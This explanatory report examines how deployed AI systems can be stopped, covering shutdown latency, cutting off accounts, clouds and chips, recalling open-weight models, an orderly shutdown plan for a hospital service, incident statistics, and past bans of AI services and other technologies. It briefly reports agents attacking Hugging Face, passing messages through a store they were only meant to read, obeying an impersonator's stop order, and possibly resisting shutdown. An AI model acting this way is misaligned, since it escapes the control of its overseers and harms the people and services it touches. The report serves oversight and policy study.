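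The 35 seconds also start only when someone, or the monitoring system, decides to stop the job. At one action a second each, the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face could have taken 24,500 more actions in that time. But OpenAI needed four days, almost 10,000 times as long, to trace the attack to its own agents. Olivier (2026) mentions in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* that an earlier alert at the company did not lead to the expected stop.

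### Accounts, clouds and networks

Cancelling an agent's permissions is the most selective way to stop it. A hospital can cancel an agent's permission to order drugs and still let it read the stock list. Cancellation works at once on services that check a key at every request, but some services issue passes that stay valid for a fixed time, often an hour, and the agent may keep its access until the pass expires. The agent's program may also try again with a different tool or account.

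The agents in the July break-in exchanged messages through a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to read but not change. Few officials would have thought to close that route, and Perez found no law that addresses such a channel.

An agent can also obey the wrong person. In one case he cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. Someone therefore has to verify stop orders independently of the agent. A capable system might also resist being stopped, so it must not be able to change the controls.

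If the agent's owner won't act, a cloud provider can cut off the computers on which the program or a copied model runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that providers already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much power. It cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power and network use. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work, and knowing that a customer is training a model doesn't reveal what the model will do. An order to a cloud provider therefore needs to name the customer. Cutting the electricity is cruder. It can destroy the logs investigators need, and data centres usually have batteries and generators that can keep the computers running.

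App stores and internet providers control how users reach an AI system. China's 2026 rules on human-like chatbots require app stores to refuse or remove offending apps. Removal prevents new downloads, but installed apps usually keep working until the company behind them switches off its servers. Internet providers can block those servers' addresses, but this may also block unrelated websites that share an address. This happened in Spain in 2025, when providers blocked pirated football streams.

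A stop that involves many companies is slow to organise if nobody can compel them. Antivirus companies, internet address registries and service providers formed a coalition against the Conficker worm, a program that spread between computers from November 2008. One participant said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

### Published and copied weights

An open-weight model is harder to recall than a faulty car because no registry lists the people who have it, and each of them has a complete copy that they can duplicate. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Someone with a connection of one gigabit a second can download it in about 27 minutes and then run it without a connection to the developer. If 100,000 people have downloaded the model and 99% of them obey a recall, 1,000 copies remain, and any one of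 them can be duplicated to replace those that were deleted.

Websites that host published models can remove the original, which makes it harder to find. They can also search for identical files by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and even an expert may find a retrained copy hard to recognise.

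Deletion is hard to verify even when one known company holds the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. The commission relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them. The threat of a perjury charge may persuade a company with offices and managers, but it has little effect on an anonymous user abroad.

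*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to govern models already in use and finds that 15 rest on technology that major providers already run. Those controls work when the provider cooperates and users have modest skill. A person who has a published model's weights can remove its built-in controls by training it further, although controls on an outside platform may survive. None of the 20 is adequate against a state with advanced technical skills that runs the model itself.

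A recall order can reduce use of a published model even after people have downloaded it. A 200-gigabyte model doesn't fit in the memory of an ordinary home graphics card, so many people will run it through a cloud provider or hosting company, which the government can order to stop. Such orders are becoming less effective as engineers compress capable models to run on consumer machines. A government can reliably stop a published model from spreading only before anyone downloads it.

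### Off-switches in chips

Chips are the only point of control through which a government might stop a copied model wherever it runs. Export controls already restrict who can buy advanced chips, but they don't affect what a chip does after delivery. Some engineers have proposed chips that work only while they hold a valid licence.

Ansari's hardware paper describes one design in which 10,000 small security blocks sit among a chip's working circuits. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the block disables the circuits around it until a new licence arrives. The blocks would need fewer than 400 million transistors on a chip with 80 billion, or about 0.5%.

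A regulator could stop a licensed chip by declining to renew its licence, but the chip would keep running until it used up its current allowance of operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about a week to use up an allowance of 2.4 × 10²⁰. A smaller allowance would make the stop faster, but a brief failure at the licensing office could then shut down chips that were doing nothing wrong. The licence would also apply to the chip rather than the model, so a hospital's image analysis would stop along with a dangerous agent on the same chip.

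Nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the chips to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in all. Chips sold before then would keep working without a licence. The cheapest design would adapt the counters that already measure activity on some chips, but Ansari considers it the weakest because owners can reach those counters through the chip's control software.

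### When stopping is itself dangerous

A stop order that reaches the right place can still do harm if everything stops at once. Perez compares an AI agent with an escalator, a process plant and a railway to show how the task of stopping differs between systems.

Anyone can usually stop an escalator safely, though a sudden halt may throw riders off balance. The main difficulty is getting someone to press the button. After the fatal accident near Boston in February, the transit authority ran a campaign about its emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

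A chemical plant needs a more careful shutdown because its running equipment keeps heat and pressure under control. Cutting the power can set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Trained operators follow a written sequence to shut down the plant, and automatic systems bring it to a defined safe state if a reading crosses a limit.

A stopped train endangers the one behind it. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile (1.2 km), laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the following driver. Today, a passenger who pulls the alarm on a British train between stations alerts the driver without applying the brakes, so the driver can continue to a platform where people can get out safely.

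People also need to know that their alarm has worked. At London's Holland Park station in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw little or no response. About thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

Stopping an AI agent can involve all these difficulties at once. Its users may not report a danger, and an abrupt halt may leave its work in a harmful state. Usually no single company can stop the whole agent, and the companies that run its parts may have to act in a particular order.

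A system that has stopped may still be unsafe. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes that a running locomotive kept pressurised. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people. Stopping an AI agent could cause similar harm on a smaller scale if it had cancelled a patient's old prescription but not yet entered the new one.

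### A sequence for a service that hospitals use

Suppose an AI service enters drug orders for 60 hospitals and runs coding agents for software companies. Some agents begin changing records that have nothing to do with their tasks, and a regulator with the necessary authority orders the developer to stop the service.

The developer can cut everything at once or take time to shut down in order. Taking time is better if

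h × t < D

where h is the harm the agents do per hour, t is the extra time needed, and D is the harm that an abrupt stop would cause. If the agents do $40 million of harm an hour, an orderly stop that takes two hours would cost $80 million. That is worse than an abrupt stop that causes $30 million of harm in the hospitals. But if removing the agents' most dangerous permissions first cuts the harm to $2 million an hour, the two hours cost only about $4 million.

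The following sequence starts with those permissions:

1. **First 10 minutes.** The developer confirms the order by calling the regulator on a number it already has. At the same time, engineers remove the agents' power to change records, send payments or start new tasks, and copy the logs to storage the agents cannot alter. Hospital staff start entering drug orders themselves.
2. **10 to 40 minutes.** The developer warns every customer and confirms that each hospital has received the message. Hospitals switch to printed medication lists and treat the most urgent patients first. Software companies pause their releases.
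3. **40 to 100 minutes.** Staff go through the unfinished tasks. They complete or reverse a half-finished database transfer, and cancel any messages and payments still waiting to go out.
4. **100 to 110 minutes.** The developer stops the model's output. Its customers and their cloud providers then shut down the agents' programs and cancel the remaining keys. If they skipped this second step, a program could still carry out instructions it had already received.
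5. **110 to 120 minutes.** An outside inspector sends test requests to the service, and each company confirms in writing that its part has stopped.

People then have to find and repair any damage the agents did before the stop, because switching off a model doesn't correct a wrong dose or recall a sent message.

The order of the steps should depend on the danger. In June, officials feared what the public might get Fable 5 to produce, so removing an agent's permissions would not have helped. In a case like that, the developer should cut off public access first. If it can safely restrict the hospitals' accounts, it should leave them running a little longer.

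None of this works unless the companies discuss it before an emergency. Perez wants a plan, agreed before the system goes into use, that binds every company whose help a stop requires. He would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI, such as sorting patients by urgency. He finds no such duty in existing rules on emergency planning or in AI law. Perez also proposes delaying some irreversible actions, for example by keeping deleted files recoverable, so that there is time to prevent them with a stop.

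### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez also studied how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his coding rules and had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400.

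Neither model had access to the other's answers. For each incident, both read a summary and up to eight reports, then answered whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether a stop had been feasible. They agreed on the first question in 91% of incidents, the second in 80% and the third in 60%. Perez settled some disagreements himself and the rest by rules he had fixed in advance. Under the last rule, he used whichever answer was worse for his argument. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

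Nothing stopped the system in 972 cases, or 80%. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut systems off in 34. An automatic cut-off inside the system worked in 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents where nobody stopped the system, someone could have done so with the means available. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority or the technical means was missing.

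| Incidents | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| All 632 | 506 | 126 |
| Harm from information, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Systems acting with little supervision (any harm) | 5 | 30 |

These figures suggest that different harms need different remedies. A new legal power could help with a biased scoring program that its operator can already switch off. It would do little about a robot that cannot detect danger in time, so lawmakers would first have to require its maker to add that ability.

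The 80% figure is easy to misread because the database collects things that went wrong, so a stop that prevented harm is less likely to appear in it. Perez also counts a stop only if it interrupted the harm. When a security robot ran into a small child in a California shopping mall in 2016, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez counts the incident as having no stop. Many harms of this kind end before any official could act.

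The split between law and technology depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told both models to treat harmful AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those cases counted as technical gaps, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. Perez also checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five of the answers.

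The evidence on AI agents is even thinner. Of the 30 technical gaps among systems that act with little supervision, 15 involve vehicles, 8 involve robots and only 6 involve software agents. That is a reasonable basis for requiring stop controls in machines that can injure people, but six incidents are too few to learn much about how to stop software agents spread across several companies.

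## What happened when governments cut off AI services

Since 2023, several governments have cut the public off from a popular AI service. Researchers have studied two of these cases closely: Italy's block of OpenAI's ChatGPT in spring 2023, and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In both cases, many users soon found a similar tool or a way round the block. Estimates of the cost vary widely, depending on what researchers counted and for how long.

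### Italy without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses the next day and restored access on 28 April, after meeting the Garante's demands. The block began without warning and lasted 28 days, while neighbouring countries kept their access, which gave economists an unusually clean comparison.

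ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy blocked it, and few companies had built it into their work. Even in November 2023, it had only about 100 million weekly users worldwide. The Italian studies therefore measure the loss of a new tool that people used lightly.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, published the first results while Italy's block on ChatGPT was still in force. For *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they followed 8,193 users in Italy, Austria and France of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italy with the change in Austria and France, which kept ChatGPT, a method called difference-in-differences. The change in those two countries shows roughly what would have happened in Italy without the block. The method accounts for lasting differences between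 countries and for events that affect all of them, but not for an unrelated Italian event in the same week.

Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured releases, which are finished versions of programs that others can install. On an average day, about 24 in every 1,000 developers in a company or other organisation issued one. After Italy's block began, the figure rose by about 2 in Austria and France. If Italy also started at 24, its figure fell by 10, to about 14. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, −10 − 2 = −12, or half of the original 24. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that Italian output fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered.

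The 50% estimate comes from a sample of only about 960 Italian developers with an organisation, and amounts to about a dozen fewer of them issuing a release each day. The margin of error runs from roughly 10% to 90%. Broader measures of activity did not change significantly, nor did releases by developers without an organisation.

The evidence that people tried to evade the block is stronger. Many turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user in Rome appear to be in Paris. On the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher, on a 100-point index, than the pattern in other EU countries predicted. Over the working week, use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that output fell because developers spent time looking for a way round the block. The timing fits, but the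 search data don't show whether the developers whose output fell were the ones searching.

### Why the estimates differ

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days before and after the block. This time they measured whether a developer had done any productive work on a given day, and found no significant effect on overall output.

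Less experienced developers did more work after the cutoff. They were about 10% more likely to be active on the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced developers closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs or requests for improvements. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that the ChatGPT of 2023 misled beginners. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also consider a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT was a distraction.

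Those two papers cover only the first days of the block, but *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks: eight before the block, the four it lasted and four afterwards. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, measured by new projects, saved changes to code and proposals to add code to a project. Developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. Reviews, discussions and bug reports rose by 9.6% when access returned.

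Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners lost the most productivity, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky had found beginners doing better. Both results could be right if beginners benefited from a few days without bad answers but missed the help later. Different samples and measures could also explain the difference. The 6.4% figure is the most useful of the three estimates for an official planning a cutoff of several weeks, because it covers the whole block. But a 16-week comparison also gives unrelated events in one country more time to affect the result.

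### What investors and the public thought

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured how Italy's block of ChatGPT affected share prices. The researchers, from Washington University in St. Louis and the National University of Singapore, estimated how much of each industry's work ChatGPT could do, then matched Italian companies with European companies of similar size and profitability in the same industry. During the block, shares in the Italian companies most exposed to ChatGPT did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed ones, after allowing for how the matched companies performed. Washington University's own account, *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023), puts the loss in the most exposed industries at 8.7% and adds that newer and smaller companies did about 7% worse than larger, established ones.

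Lost work alone can hardly explain a fall of that size. If a company's shares are worth 15 times its yearly profit, 9% of its value equals about 16 months of profit, and the block lasted less than a month. Investors may have expected stricter rules on AI in Italy for years to come. The shares of exposed companies did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which is consistent with that explanation but also with an unrelated decline. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly.

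Jeremy Bertomeu, one of the researchers, criticised the Garante for acting without doing a cost-benefit analysis or consulting the people affected. His study provides part of such an analysis, but it doesn't put a value on the privacy the block was meant to protect. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on financial analysts. Analysts in Italy issued fewer profit forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between buying and selling prices for shares also widened, which makes trading more expensive.

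The 2023 paper also explains why companies may have had more trouble than programmers evading the block. Many programmers who write public code work for themselves or for small firms and can install a VPN when they like. Large companies often forbid VPNs on their networks, so a block that an individual can evade in minutes may still work against a bank or a listed company.

Public opinion turned against the block while it lasted. Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, analysed 15,005 Italian posts about ChatGPT on Twitter (now X). The share with a negative tone rose from 34% in the week before the block to 61% during it, then fell to 36% the week after. About 71% of the posts appeared in the first 11 days.

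The three researchers also read a random sample of 750 posts and found 152 that argued for or against the block, 100 of them against. The most common complaints were that the measure was authoritarian, that Italy would fall behind other countries, and that other companies already had everyone's data. Supporters mostly mentioned privacy, and some worried that unsafe VPNs would expose people's data further. In the same sample, 17 posts explained how to use a VPN to reach ChatGPT and 14 came from people who said they were doing so.

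Searches for PizzaGPT, an Italian website that passed users' questions to OpenAI's model, also rose sharply. Bolici and colleagues conclude that bans on such technologies are probably ineffective. Their evidence shows that many people wanted to evade Italy's ban, but not how many succeeded. People who post about ChatGPT are also not typical of Italians.

### DeepSeek and Grok

The Garante acted again in January 2025, against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. On 28 January it asked the two companies behind it how they handled personal data. They replied the next day that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, had never entered the Italian market and were not subject to EU data protection law. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) rejected that defence and ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. Among other breaches, it found that they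 stored the data in China without the required safeguards and published their privacy policy only in English.

On the day of the order, DeepSeek's app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked and existing users could log in. A regulator that checked only the app stores would have thought the service was offline. DeepSeek's main models were also open-weight, so people could run them without the company.

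South Korea took a milder approach two weeks later. DeepSeek agreed with the country's privacy regulator to suspend downloads of its app from 15 February 2025, and they resumed on 28 April. People who already had the app could keep using it and the website stayed open, so the suspension did little to reduce existing use.

Indonesia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia blocked it a day later, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after the company had promised stronger safeguards. Users could get round either block with a VPN, but the blocks still put pressure on the company. Both governments wanted to change what Grok would produce as well as who could use it, so evasion is only one measure of whether the blocks worked.

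### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Users could not get around the June 2026 withdrawal with a VPN because Anthropic had switched its models off at the source. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic announced a partial return of Mythos 5 on 27 June and learned on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Counting from 12 June, the controls lasted 18 days and the public was without Fable 5 for 19.

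In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), Harvard researcher Yining Hua used the withdrawal to test how much a stronger model helps programmers. She followed 297 GitHub users who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the order. She compared them with 8,908 developers who used Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best public model, and never used Fable. Her main measure was the merge rate, the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that became part of a project within seven days.

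Former Fable users switched almost at once, mostly to Opus 4.8. They had used Fable for 82.3% of their pull requests while it was available, and they named Opus 4.8 in 74.6% during the suspension. Their merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable than without it, but the margin of error runs from −1.4 to +4.3 points, so the true effect could be zero. They opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, about the same as the 4.8 a day before Fable's release.

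On SWE-Bench Pro, a standard programming test, Fable scored 80.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. Hua suspects that the gap made little difference because developers mostly give AI tasks that the older model can already do. Only 26.9% of the group's pull requests named Fable again in the two weeks after its return, which suggests that many developers didn't miss it much. Cost, usage limits and the release of a new Anthropic model on 30 June may partly explain the low share.

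The merge rate is a rough measure of the loss. Developers merged their own work in 95% of the 2,019 pull requests that Hua examined more closely, so a merge mainly shows that a developer was satisfied with the work. The Fable users already had about 93% of their changes merged before the model's release, which left little room for improvement. The merge rate would also be the same if a developer spent three hours on a task instead of one. Finally, the group had only three days to get used to Fable.

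Some programmers can change models just by picking another name from a menu, but a company that has built a product on one model has to test the product again with the substitute. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued the government, was such a company. Hua's figures don't include the work of retesting.

Computer security professionals complained the loudest. According to SC Media, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, sent an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the controls. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, said the restriction bound defenders but not attackers. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* argued that attackers can use foreign models, open-weight models or older techniques, while defenders lose a tool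 that helps them find and fix flaws quickly.

The argument is strongest if attackers have something nearly as good. If they don't, the withdrawal also takes the best tool away from attackers. The Next Web mentioned a report that some executives who signed the letter had warned in April about the dangers of Mythos. Those positions are compatible if the signatories wanted defenders to have the model before the public did. Nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unfixed, or the attacks that didn't happen, because of the 19-day withdrawal.

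### The turn to Chinese models

Froman thought the order would matter most to users outside the United States. They would have to choose between American models they could lose access to at any time and domestic or open-weight models, largely Chinese, that were somewhat less capable. He expected some countries to accept weaker models in return for control over them.

By July, Forkast reported, Chinese models handled 46.4% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, and American models handled 35.7%. Forkast presented this as companies getting around American restrictions, but the weekly figures for June only weakly support that explanation. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% in the last full week of June. Total traffic grew from about 29 trillion to 32 trillion tokens over the same period, so Anthropic's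 traffic fell by only about 6% and remained higher than in the week before the release.

The release of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 also affected the figures. It became available with open weights in the week after the order, and its share of traffic rose from zero to 6.7% within two weeks. Chinese models are often much cheaper, and they were gaining users before June. OpenRouter's customers can change models more easily than most companies, so any shift may be larger in its traffic than elsewhere. Fear of losing access may have influenced some customers, but its effect can't be distinguished from those of price and novelty in the June figures.

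### From short blocks to a lasting ban

The table brings the cases together.

| Case | Length | How people evaded it | Substitute at hand | Estimated cost | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 28 days | VPNs and Tor | GitHub's coding assistant Copilot; PizzaGPT | Programmers' productivity down 6.4% over the whole block; shares of exposed companies down about 9% against others | OpenAI met the Garante's demands |
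| DeepSeek in Italy, from January 2025 | No end date in the order | Website and existing accounts | Other chatbots; DeepSeek's published weights | Unknown | The order left further steps to an investigation |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | 72 days, new downloads only | Website and installed apps | Other chatbots; DeepSeek's published weights | Unknown | DeepSeek changed its privacy practices |
| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | 22 days | VPNs | Other chatbots and image generators | Unknown | Conditional return after promises of safeguards |
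| Grok in Malaysia, 2026 | 12 days | VPNs | Other chatbots and image generators | Unknown | Return after promises of safeguards |
| Fable 5 worldwide, 2026 | 19 days | Not possible, since the model was off | Claude Opus 4.8 | No significant change in programmers' merge rate | The Commerce Department lifted the controls |

These cases are a poor guide to a lasting ban, partly because people use AI far more now. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about twelve times ChatGPT's figure for November 2023. The average loss across a profession is roughly

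average loss = u × ℓ

where u is the share of its members who use the tool and ℓ is the loss for each of them. Suppose that 40% of Italian programmers used ChatGPT in 2023. The average loss of 6.4% then means that each user lost 16%. If 90% use such a tool today and each would lose the same amount, the average loss would be 14.4%. The loss per user may have changed as well. A chatbot that answered questions in 2023 was easier to do without than an agent that now writes and tests whole programs.

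People also behave differently when they expect a service to return. In Italy, most observers expected OpenAI and the Garante to reach an agreement. In June 2026, prediction markets put the chance of Fable returning before 1 July at about 70%, and it returned on 1 July. A programmer who expects to wait three weeks can postpone a difficult task, and a company can leave its product unchanged. Under a lasting ban, they would have to retrain staff, buy other tools or move work abroad. Some of these changes would reduce the disruption over time, while others would make the ban harder to enforce. Evasion could also grow as people set up illegal services, or shrink as the government blocked the easy workarounds.

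None of the estimates includes the benefits of a block, such as personal data that stayed private or sexualised images that nobody made. Researchers have so far measured mainly the harms, but officials need to weigh them against the benefits to judge whether a block was worthwhile.

A ban on a whole class of systems would also do more harm than these cases suggest, because each government restricted only one company's products. Hua's programmers lost so little because Opus 4.8 was available in the same program on the same evening. A ban on every model above a certain capability could have removed Opus 4.8 too.

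## Bans on other widely used technologies: which held and why

AI blocks have been too short and too narrow to reveal whether a broad ban would last, but governments have more experience of banning other technologies that people already used. Six cases from the past four decades ended very differently, and five questions help to explain why:

- How many actors had to comply?
- Could the government see whether they complied?
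- Was a substitute at hand?
- How much did people depend on the technology?
- Did courts and voters stand behind the measure?

### Two bans that held

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash. US regulators followed on 13 March, after most other countries had acted. Nobody yet knew for certain what had caused the second crash, so regulators grounded every MAX, whatever its condition or crew. The US grounding lasted 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software and regulators had required new pilot training.

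When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, only 59 airlines were flying the 387 planes in service. An airliner broadcasts its position and needs permission to take off, so regulators could have spotted a forbidden flight within minutes. The MAX made up fewer than 2% of the world's airliners, and even Southwest, its largest operator, had only 34 in a fleet of about 750. Airlines kept older jets flying, leased others and cancelled some flights. They sought compensation from Boeing but did not challenge the order. From March 2020 the pandemic kept passengers at home, which made the last eight months of the grounding much easier for airlines to bear.

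People depended far more on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. CFCs destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later agreed to end it almost completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. Every country has joined the treaty, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040.

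The treaty worked on a small number of chemical makers. It limits each country's consumption, defined as

consumption = production + imports − exports

Officials could enforce the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFCs by checking factories and customs records, without inspecting homes. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, resisted controls for years, but in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. By then it was developing replacements that it could sell. Owners could keep their old refrigerators, and new ones cooled food just as well. Rich countries also paid to convert factories in poorer countries, and the treaty's members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined.

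Some producers broke the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012. Researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again by 2019. The increase was less than 4% of the gas's peak emissions in the 1980s, so it slowed the ozone layer's recovery but did not undo the ban.

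### Two bans that held in part

BP's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and starting a huge oil spill. In late May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar banned new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet (152 metres) for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells. Existing wells could keep producing, so the country lost little oil. But the Gulf coast depended on the work, and the federal government later estimated that the ban had temporarily eliminated 8,000 to 12,000 jobs.

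Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply ships for the rigs, sued, and on 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium. He held that the Interior Department had not explained why one rig's failure justified stopping all of them. The department's safety report had also wrongly implied that its outside engineers endorsed the blanket moratorium.

An appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium, so Salazar issued a new one on 12 July, based on a rig's equipment instead of the water's depth. He lifted it on 12 October, seven weeks early. Feldman's order had little effect on drilling, because companies would not restart costly wells that the department might soon stop again. They also needed permits under new safety rules, and the department did not approve the first for a deepwater well of the kind the moratorium had stopped until 28 February 2011. The pause therefore lasted about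 nine months, although Feldman had blocked the first moratorium after less than four weeks.

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining met no obstacle in court, but the government had to enforce it against many people. Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to record transactions and earn new coins. In April 2021 China had about 46% of the world's Bitcoin computing power, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The central government announced a crackdown in May, and provinces began to cut off the mines' electricity. Sichuan told power companies to disconnect 26 suspected mines within two days. In September the government confirmed that it would phase out mining and declared all cryptocurrency trading illegal.

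The Cambridge researchers' estimate of China's share of Bitcoin mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22% in September. They suspected that some miners had never stopped and had used foreign internet connections to hide their location. In late 2025 Reuters cited an industry estimate of 14%. China had removed most of the industry, but this did little harm to Bitcoin. Its software makes mining easier when computers drop out, so the remaining miners could soon produce coins at the usual rate. Many Chinese miners shipped their machines to the United States or Kazakhstan, and by the end of 2021 the network had about as much computing power as before.

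### Two bans that politics ended

In April 2024 the US Congress gave ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, until 19 January 2025 to sell its American business. After that date, app stores and hosting companies would face fines of up to $5,000 for each user they served. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the fines could in theory total $850 billion. Large majorities of both parties voted for the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously two days before the deadline.

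TikTok went offline on the evening of 18 January and was back the next day, after President-elect Trump promised to delay the ban. He then suspended enforcement by executive order for a year. Apple and Google removed the app but restored it in February, after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be penalised. Support for a ban had already fallen from 50% of adults in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024, according to Pew Research Center polls. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred the business to a joint venture in which it kept just under 20%. Congress had wanted a sale more than a ban, so the threat partly worked even though the government never enforced the ban.

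Nepal enforced a ban on 26 social media platforms for four days. On 4 September 2025 the government told internet providers to block the platforms, which included Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, because they had not registered with the authorities. Nepal's Supreme Court had recently supported compulsory registration, but roughly half the population used social media, and families relied on it to call relatives working abroad. TikTok and Viber had registered and stayed available. Proton, which sells VPNs, reported that sign-ups from Nepal rose by 8,000%.

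Young Nepalis who were already angry about corruption protested on 8 September 2025, and police killed 19 of them that day. The government lifted the social media ban that night, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned on 9 September. More than 70 people died in the unrest. Corruption was a deeper cause than the ban, but the ban gave millions of people a shared grievance all at once.

| Case | Who had to comply | Compliance visible? | Substitute | Dependence | Courts and voters | Outcome |
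|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | 59 airlines | Yes | Other airliners | Low | No serious challenge | Held for 20 months |
| CFCs | A small number of chemical makers | Mostly | New gases | High at first | Broad support | Has held for decades |
| Deepwater drilling | Operators of 33 wells | Yes | Existing wells and imports | High on the Gulf coast | Court blocked it | Order fell, but drilling stayed paused for nine months |
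| Bitcoin mining in China | Thousands of miners | Partly, through electricity use | Mining abroad | Low | No independent courts or free elections | Most mining left, some hid |
| TikTok | Two app stores and a few hosts | Yes | Similar video apps | High | Court in favour, president against, voters divided | Never enforced |
| Social media in Nepal | Internet providers | Yes | VPNs and two registered apps | High | Court backed registration, protesters opposed the block | Lasted four days |

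### What separates the bans that held

The number of companies or people a government must act against affects how quickly a ban can start, but doesn't explain how long it lasts. TikTok and the social media platforms in Nepal could each be cut off through a few companies, and both were soon back. China had to find thousands of cryptocurrency miners and still removed most of them. The visibility of compliance also does little to explain which bans lasted, because officials could see whether people were complying in nearly every case.

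The bans also differed in how easily people could switch to a substitute. An airline passenger hardly notices which model of plane arrives, and people use a refrigerator with a new gas just as they used the old one. But a TikTok star who moves to another app leaves her followers behind, and a Nepali family can't change messaging apps unless their relatives abroad do too. AI models are as easy to replace as planes as long as similar ones remain on sale, because a programmer can change models without waiting for anyone else.

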